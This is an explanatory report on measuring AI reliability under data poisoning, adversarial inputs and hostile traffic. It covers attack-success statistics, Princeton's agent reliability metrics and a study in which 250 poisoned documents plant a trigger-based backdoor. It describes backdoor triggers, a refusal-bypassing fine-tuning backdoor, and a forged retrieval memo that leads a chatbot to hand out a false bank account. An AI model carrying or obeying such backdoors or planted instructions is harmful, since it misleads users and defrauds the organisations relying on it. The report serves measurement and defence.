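# Measuring the Reliability of AI Outputs under Data Poisoning and Adversarial Load

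## Reliability, poisoning and load: what is being measured

The reliability of an AI system's outputs is how dependably the system gives correct and acceptable answers over repeated runs and changing conditions. Reliability differs from the average score on a test, because a system with a high average can still fail regularly on certain questions or when someone attacks it. An attacker can make it fail by planting bad data, crafting an input or straining its servers.

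A company might have a chatbot that answers employees' questions about expenses, contracts and leave by searching the company's documents. Someone with access to the shared drive adds a memo announcing a new bank account for supplier payments, and the chatbot then gives that account number to anyone who asks where to pay an invoice. Someone else ends a question with a carefully chosen string of words, and the chatbot discloses salary records it should have withheld. Another person sends a few hundred questions designed to produce extremely long answers. The chatbot's other answers are still correct, but they take four minutes to arrive, and many employees give up waiting. A test of fifty ordinary questions, run when few people are using the chatbot, would probably catch none of these problems.

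### Where attacks get in

The assistant runs on a large language model, which its developer built in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the open web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens (word pieces) for a model with 520 billion parameters. Nobody can check that much text by hand, and no single party controls it. A training set may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys some of the listed domains can change what the developer downloads.

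The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of example answers and on human ratings of its replies, to make it helpful and to teach it what to refuse. These data may come from many contributors, and a dishonest one can add poisoned data.

The company then connects the finished model to its documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model's parameters do not change, so the forged memo can take effect without a training run, as long as the search retrieves it. Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. The last stage is serving, the daily work of running the model on shared machines, which usually process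 requests together in batches.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage and by goal. An attacker can tamper with what the model learns during training, or attack the finished model during deployment through its inputs or the outside material it reads. The main types by goal are availability attacks, which keep other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system; integrity attacks, which make the system produce what the attacker wants; and privacy attacks, which extract restricted information, such as the salary records. For models that generate text or images, they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

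Attacks at the same stage can have different goals. The taxonomy lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity, and the two kinds look different in a test. An attacker targeting availability might corrupt enough of a spam filter's training messages to make the filter unusable, and an ordinary accuracy test will reveal the damage at once. An attacker targeting integrity can have a narrower aim, planting examples that pair a rare phrase with some chosen behaviour so that the model learns the link. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. For an image model, the trigger can be a small square of white pixels. A backdoored model can get full marks on the accuracy test because no test question contains the trigger. To measure the backdoor, a tester who knows the trigger has to run the same questions with and without it.

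In the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues and in the EU's AI Act, data poisoning refers to attacks on training data. The Vassilev taxonomy classifies a forged document in a search index as indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that the model reads. This report uses "data poisoning" for both, since in both cases somebody plants data to change the outputs. With an adversarial input, the attacker leaves the stored data alone and instead crafts what goes into the model at the moment of use.

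### Reliability, robustness and load

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework now under revision, takes its definitions from an international standard. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Only robustness, in these definitions, covers performance as conditions change. This report uses "reliability" more broadly to include both, which is closer to the usage of researchers at Princeton, who have broken the idea into twelve metrics.

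Stability under load is how little output quality, response time and completion rate change as traffic grows or becomes hostile. Software testers have long measured it under non-hostile traffic. *Load testing*, a glossary entry from the software-testing company imbus, gives the usual definition of a load test as an evaluation of how a system behaves under varying loads, from low through typical to peak use. The Australian government's *Statement 28*, part of its testing rules for AI systems in public agencies, requires agencies to test response times under various loads and, separately, the reliability of AI output under extreme conditions. It lists dataset poisoning as an example of adversarial testing, which agencies only "should" do, so an agency could meet every binding requirement on the list without testing for poisoning.

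"Adversarial load" has no standard definition. Vassilev and colleagues do not include it in their glossary, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. The definition of a load test covers the amount of traffic but not who sends it. This report uses the term to mean the volume and mix of hostile requests that a running system must handle alongside ordinary ones.

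The proportion of hostile requests can affect a system's load more than the total number of requests. *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a study of prompts that push a model into very long reasoning, simulated one serving unit of eight graphics processors that handled requests in order of arrival. With responses capped at about 32,000 tokens, hostile prompts took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests, and 48.3% when they made up 5%. A hostile request therefore took as much computing time, on average, as 18 to 26 ordinary ones. The simulation drew on only 100 ordinary requests and ten attack prompts, and the ordinary requests were short factual questions. The difference would be smaller on a service whose regular users also ask for long answers.

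It is hard to know how much hostile traffic a real AI service receives. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) reports that there is no known public dataset that labels such traffic as benign or hostile. Providers have good reason not to release one, since it would reveal how much hostile traffic got past them and help attackers evade their detectors. For planning, the paper assumes a deliberately low rate of one hostile transaction in 10,000. At that rate, a researcher would have to go through ten million transactions to collect a thousand hostile ones. Anyone who tests a system under adversarial load therefore has to choose the mix of benign and hostile traffic, and the result applies to that mix.

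### Counting successes and failures

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, under a stated rule for counting success. When there are thousands of outputs to mark, they often use a judge, a language model that decides whether an output is correct, harmful or a successful attack.

The rule for counting successes can affect an attack success rate (ASR) more than anything else does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and an older attack, GCG, had 31% on the same model. For each harmful request, the judge scored the most promising of 392 responses from Generation Exploitation but only a single response from GCG. If one try works 1% of the time, at least one of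 392 tries will work about 98% of the time, so the gap is poor evidence that the newer attack is better.

They also took 160 requests from another study, with no attack added, and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They ran each request 50 times at a setting that makes the model's answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% with one try per request, though it used a somewhat different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using dating apps.

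Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when the counting rule is the same. Suppose exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. On the second, it detects 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

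Repeated tries have their own notation. Let p be the chance that one run succeeds, and suppose that the runs are independent and that p is the same for all of them. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

The pass@k measure comes from code generation, where a system can try many solutions and automatic tests pick out one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which consistency matters more than eventually finding a solution.

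A system that is right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being right 100 times in a row.

| Right on one run | Right on all of 10 runs | Right on all of 100 runs | Wrong at least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, where a "pass" is a successful attack. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. An accounts clerk who relies on the assistant for every invoice needs all the answers to be right, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass, where a "pass" is a correct answer.

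Both formulas are inaccurate when tasks differ in difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%. Squaring that average gives a 12% chance of succeeding twice on the same task, but calculating task by task gives 19%. For at least one success in two tries, the average gives 58% and the task-by-task calculation gives 51%. The error can be large. In the 2024 results of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all eight of eight tries on about 2% of them. The measured figure was about 25%, which suggests that it solved some tasks nearly every time and others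 hardly ever.

Runs can also share a hidden condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that p^k then understates, or at best equals, the chance that all k runs succeed, because successes and failures cluster. In the forged memo example, a hundred employees who ask about the same supplier do not get independent answers. Earlier runs may also affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimates assume a reset between trials, so that no trial affects the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates that assumption.

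To estimate pass^k from n recorded runs of a task, testers take every possible selection of k runs and calculate the share that contains only successes. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 50%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fifth power would give 59%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. Both methods require repeated runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations of AI agents report only pass@1, the single-try success rate, and too often base it on one run.

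A system that passes every trial in a test can still fail later. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 clean trials, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. A company that tries 300 attacks on its assistant without success has therefore not ruled out a success rate of 1%, at which an attacker with 392 independent tries would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule also assumes that future inputs resemble the ones tested, so 3,000 clean answers are no evidence against a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

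## Reliability without an attacker: the Princeton agent study

An attack test needs a baseline, because if an assistant gets one answer in five wrong when nobody is attacking it, a single wrong answer during an attack is weak evidence that the attack worked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this ordinary unreliability in agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a booking database to carry out tasks. The Princeton researchers excluded adversarial attacks and tested only natural variation and accidental faults. They scored 15 models on 12 metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

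### Where the four dimensions come from

All four come from industries where a failure can kill people. For consistency, US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time it gets the same inputs. For robustness, a car safety standard covers sensor limitations, which can cause failures even when every component works as designed. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each one is, so that failures are at least predictable. For safety, aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

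Engineers in these industries use "reliability" in much the same sense as NIST and usually express it as a probability. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and under what conditions it will run. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these for agents. An agent might reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it might encounter any web page or instruction. They therefore offer their metrics as a working way to measure reliability, without claiming to redefine it.

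### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers ran every task five times and recorded p̂, the share of runs that succeeded. The score for a task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

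An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. An agent that succeeds in only 2 of 10 also scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores 1, so a high score is not evidence that the answers are right. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%, but its consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.83, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

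Consistency is still useful alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents are both right 60% of the time. Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks, so it scores 1 for consistency. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task and would score 0.04 over many runs. A company can find out which tasks agent A fails and give them to its staff, but it can't do this with agent B.

Five runs per task are too few for an exact score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure, and its expected score is 0.2. An early version of the paper had a more serious problem. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an error in the variance calculation gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs had different outcomes. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the researchers corrected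 the formula.

Two other consistency metrics compare the agent's steps across runs, one by the types of action and the other by their order. Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. The researchers divide each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, average these ratios and take exp(−average), so an agent that always uses the same resources scores 1.

### Robustness and fault injection

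The researchers measure accuracy under normal conditions, Acc₀, then change one thing and measure accuracy again. Each robustness metric is the new accuracy divided by Acc₀, capped at 1.

| Metric | Formula | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault robustness | min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1) | Tool calls failed at random, for example with a timeout or server error |
| Environment robustness | min(Acc_env / Acc₀, 1) | Tools used different names and formats, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" |
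| Prompt robustness | min(Acc_prompt / Acc₀, 1) | GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times with the same meaning, adding typos and abbreviations |

The study used fault injection, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how it responds. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals for sending too many requests 20%, network failures 15%, and damaged or empty responses the remaining 10%.

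The test is milder than a 20% fault rate would be without retries. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. That may be part of the reason most models scored close to 1. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) instead injects faults at several levels of intensity, which can show where performance starts to break down.

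Because the robustness score is a ratio, it also doesn't show how many tasks a model could solve in the first place. Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97, but it solved only about five of the 26 tasks to begin with.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Predictability concerns whether an agent can detect its own failures. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, then converted the rating to a 0-to-1 scale.

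An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers sort N tasks into bins by confidence. For each bin b, they take the number of tasks n_b, the share that succeeded ȳ_b and the average confidence c̄_b, and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

An agent that is right on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings can't show which answers to check. Discrimination, a separate metric, measures how well the ratings distinguish successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence.

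The Brier score reflects both qualities. With cᵢ as the confidence on task i, and yᵢ as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the study's version is

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

for T tasks. The agent that always states 70% gets 0.79. Another agent, also right 70% of the time, might state 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration is lower, at about 0.88, because it is somewhat underconfident about its successes and overconfident about its failures. Its Brier score is 0.97, which is a fair reflection of how much more useful its ratings are.

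The Brier score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that states 95% confidence on every task would score 0.28 if it were right on 20% of tasks and 0.82 if it were right on 80%, even though it would be no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

For safety, GPT-4o acted as the judge and checked each record of a task against a list of rules. On the airline tasks, for example, the agent had to verify the customer's identity and refund the correct amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with a violation, the researchers take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights, so a higher score means less harm. Together they give

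safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.4 on τ-bench, so its safety is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Despite this high score, the judge found a violation in about one of every 16 tasks.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does the worst possible harm the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would usually raise its overall score. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the metrics separate and recommends that, before the runs begin, testers set a minimum for issuing a profile.

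### What the 15 models scored

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from March 2024 to May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero where the model allowed it. For those models, any remaining differences between runs had other causes, such as how busy the server was.

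The table compares older and newer models. The scores come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
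| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
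| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Averaged over both tests, accuracy ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency improved least, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination on GAIA did not. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

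The scales explain part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability. Claude 3 Haiku already gets 0.70 for reliability on τ-bench while failing four tasks in five, so later models had less room to improve. Comparing how far each score is from perfect is fairer. On τ-bench, Google cut the error rate of its Flash models from 41% to 19%, and the reliability shortfall halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. On GAIA, the error rate of the Pro models halved, from 48% to 24%, but the shortfall only fell from 0.22 to 0.18. The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore much stronger for GAIA's open-ended tasks than for τ-bench's airline service tasks. Much of the improvement in reliability was in the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy anyway.

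### Newer models and harder tests

Some later models are considerably more consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.4 solved 65% of the tasks on an average run but only 31% all 20 times. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks on an average run (58%) but more all 20 times (47%). Claude Opus 5 solved the largest share all 20 times, 48%, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.6.

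The gap has not closed, however. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed on all five attempts rather than at least one. The best model can also depend on how people will use it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of coding agents, found that Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore suits someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra might suit someone who needs a single attempt to be right.

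A harder test produced much lower robustness than these near-perfect scores. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents' performance on ordinary tasks and on versions with several hazards in the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the hazardous versions, a ratio of about 0.50. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so rankings on ordinary tasks may not reliably predict which models perform best in difficult conditions.

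Safety also varies between runs. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave agents 110 harmless requests that could have risky consequences and ran each one five times. GPT-6 Astra acted safely in all five runs on 72.7% of the requests, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek ranks above Gemini, by 51.8% to 46.4%, if only one of the five runs has to be safe.

### Using the metrics under attack

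Testers could rerun most of the Princeton metrics with an attacker present, but some of the results would be misleading.

The robustness ratios need the least change. A tester can replace a reformatted tool response with a poisoned one, a typo with an adversarial wording, and random faults with failures caused by hostile traffic. But the averaging has to change, because an attacker will look for the wording most likely to make the agent fail. Suppose an agent solves every task with four of five wordings and fails with the fifth. Its average ratio is 0.8, but an attacker who finds the fifth wording can make it fail every time. Testers should therefore also report the worst result for each task. They also need an attack success rate (ASR) to catch backdoors.

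Outcome consistency can go up under attack. If a forged memo makes the company's chatbot give the wrong bank account to everyone who asks, the chatbot fails on every run but gets the maximum consistency score of 1. Resource consistency has a similar weakness. An attack that makes every response 20 times longer leaves the ratio of standard deviation to mean unchanged, so the score stays the same while the bill rises twentyfold. The metric also covers only successful runs, so it leaves out any task the attack prevents the agent from finishing. A better measure would be the cost under attack divided by the ordinary cost.

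The formulas for calibration and the Brier score can stay as they are, and it would be useful to know whether an agent becomes less confident after someone has misled it. But in the Princeton protocol, the agent rates its own confidence with access to the whole conversation, including any text the attacker planted. The attacker could use that text to raise the rating, so testers would also need a confidence estimate from a system that has not read the planted text.

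The safety measure would need the most revision. With an attacker present, the chance of a violation depends on how hard the attacker tries, and average severity is a poor guide when the attacker is aiming for the worst outcome. Reporting the success rate for each serious type of harm after a stated number of attempts would be more informative. The judge also needs protection, because the record it reads contains the attacker's text.

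### Recovery, exposure and the reliability of the test

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September review, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat attacks as part of reliability. They argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. The description should include any attacks the system is expected to face, and the evidence expires when someone changes the model, its documents or its tools.

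They keep the four Princeton dimensions and add two more, governability and recoverability. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict the system's decisions over time. Recoverability is whether they can detect, stop and undo a failure, and its measures include the average times to detect and repair a failure and how often a rollback works. For the forged memo, this would mean recording how many payments went out before anyone noticed and how many the company got back, which none of the twelve Princeton metrics measures.

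Pan and colleagues also apply accelerated testing to AI. Engineers have long used it to make rare failures appear sooner by running a product more often or in harsher conditions. Testers can give an agent more tasks, feed it corrupted or adversarial inputs, or inject tool faults. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but the failure rate under artificial stress is not the rate users will experience.

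Estimating the rate in real use requires a record of how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). Similarly, a list of AI incidents can't be turned into a rate if nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out.

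The test itself can be unreliable too. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The Princeton team had problems with both of its benchmarks. It used only 26 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, so the team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites before publishing the final results.

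Even a sound test can give a misleading record if each agent runs only once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks for which a benchmark had already recorded results. Depending on the model, the outcome varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks. Tasks recorded as successes tended to have worse results when repeated, and those recorded as failures tended to have better ones, so the average score barely changed despite the instability.

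## How many poisoned documents it takes: the 250-document study

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor during training has to get enough poisoned text into the training data. Researchers can measure how much is enough by training similar models on different amounts of poisoned text and testing each one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with 72 models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford.

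### Poison as a percentage

Earlier studies of pre-training usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion. One of their attacks made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, and the attack still worked after further training even when the poison was only 0.001% of the data.

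Assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, named after a 2022 model called Chinchilla, is to use about 20 training tokens for each parameter. By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one, or about 7,000 and 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

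Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage of poison was always the same amount, and their experiments couldn't show which of the two mattered. Results in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had already suggested that larger models might not be safer. With a fixed 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as one with 770 million.

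### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and on twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran all 24 set-ups with three random seeds.

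In the main series, larger models were also trained on more clean text. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, that could hide a diluting effect of the clean text. The extra runs, with half and twice the data, separate these effects by varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The random tokens were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it at any point during pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

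### Perplexity as a measure of success

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, the model gives each token a probability pᵢ based on everything before it, and

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were picking from 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because much of it is easy to predict, while a string of random tokens has very high perplexity.

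The researchers took 300 excerpts of ordinary text and had each model continue them with and without the trigger added at the end. They compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that point. They also used the continuations without the trigger to check that the model still wrote normally. A model that always produced gibberish would show little or no increase.

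An average increase in perplexity doesn't show how many continuations were gibberish, so this measure is not an attack success rate (ASR). An average increase of 200 could mean that every continuation rose from 20 to 220, or that half rose to 420 and half stayed at 20. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this problem by using a separate model to calculate the perplexity of each response. They counted any response above 100 as gibberish and could then calculate the percentage of responses that were gibberish.

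Perplexity is also useful only when the planted behaviour looks strange. If a backdoor made the company chatbot give out a false bank account number in a fluent sentence, the perplexity would be about normal.

### Results at each dose

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 and 500. The table gives the 250-document results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts.

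| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion, a share about 22 times smaller.

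The attack was weakest on the smallest model, which began to produce gibberish only about three-quarters of the way through training. If clean text diluted the poison, the attack should have been weakest on the largest model. With 500 documents, the results were similar across the four model sizes, and all ended with an increase of between about 355 and 460.

Halving or doubling the amount of clean training data made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed. The model with 600 million parameters began producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The model with 2 billion parameters began doing so after about 100 to 200.

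The smallest dose that worked was 250 poisoned documents, but the true minimum may be lower. The researchers tested no doses between 100 and 250, and the two largest models began to respond after 100 to 125 poisoned ones. All 24 models trained on 250 acquired the backdoor, but by the 3/n rule, the true failure rate at that dose could still be about 12%.

### A second backdoor, and fine-tuning

Full pre-training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through training. A trigger of three Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. The team could count the switches directly, which gave them an ordinary attack success rate (ASR).

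The researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Grouping also had some effect. A model adjusts its parameters after each training batch, a set of examples it processes together, and each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. An attacker's documents would probably be scattered widely through the training data anyway.

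The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and used GPT-4o to judge whether it complied. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also planted both backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

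The "near" in the paper's "near-constant" reflects a very weak dependence on the amount of data. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same attack success rate (ASR). The formula for Llama gives about three more, and the one for Pythia's pre-training doesn't include the amount of data at all. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

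The learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate (ASR) from 90 to 20.

### Further training on clean data

After poisoning Pythia, the researchers continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, which weakened the backdoors. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at rates that differed greatly depending on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures, too few to establish a general rule for how mixing affects the rate.

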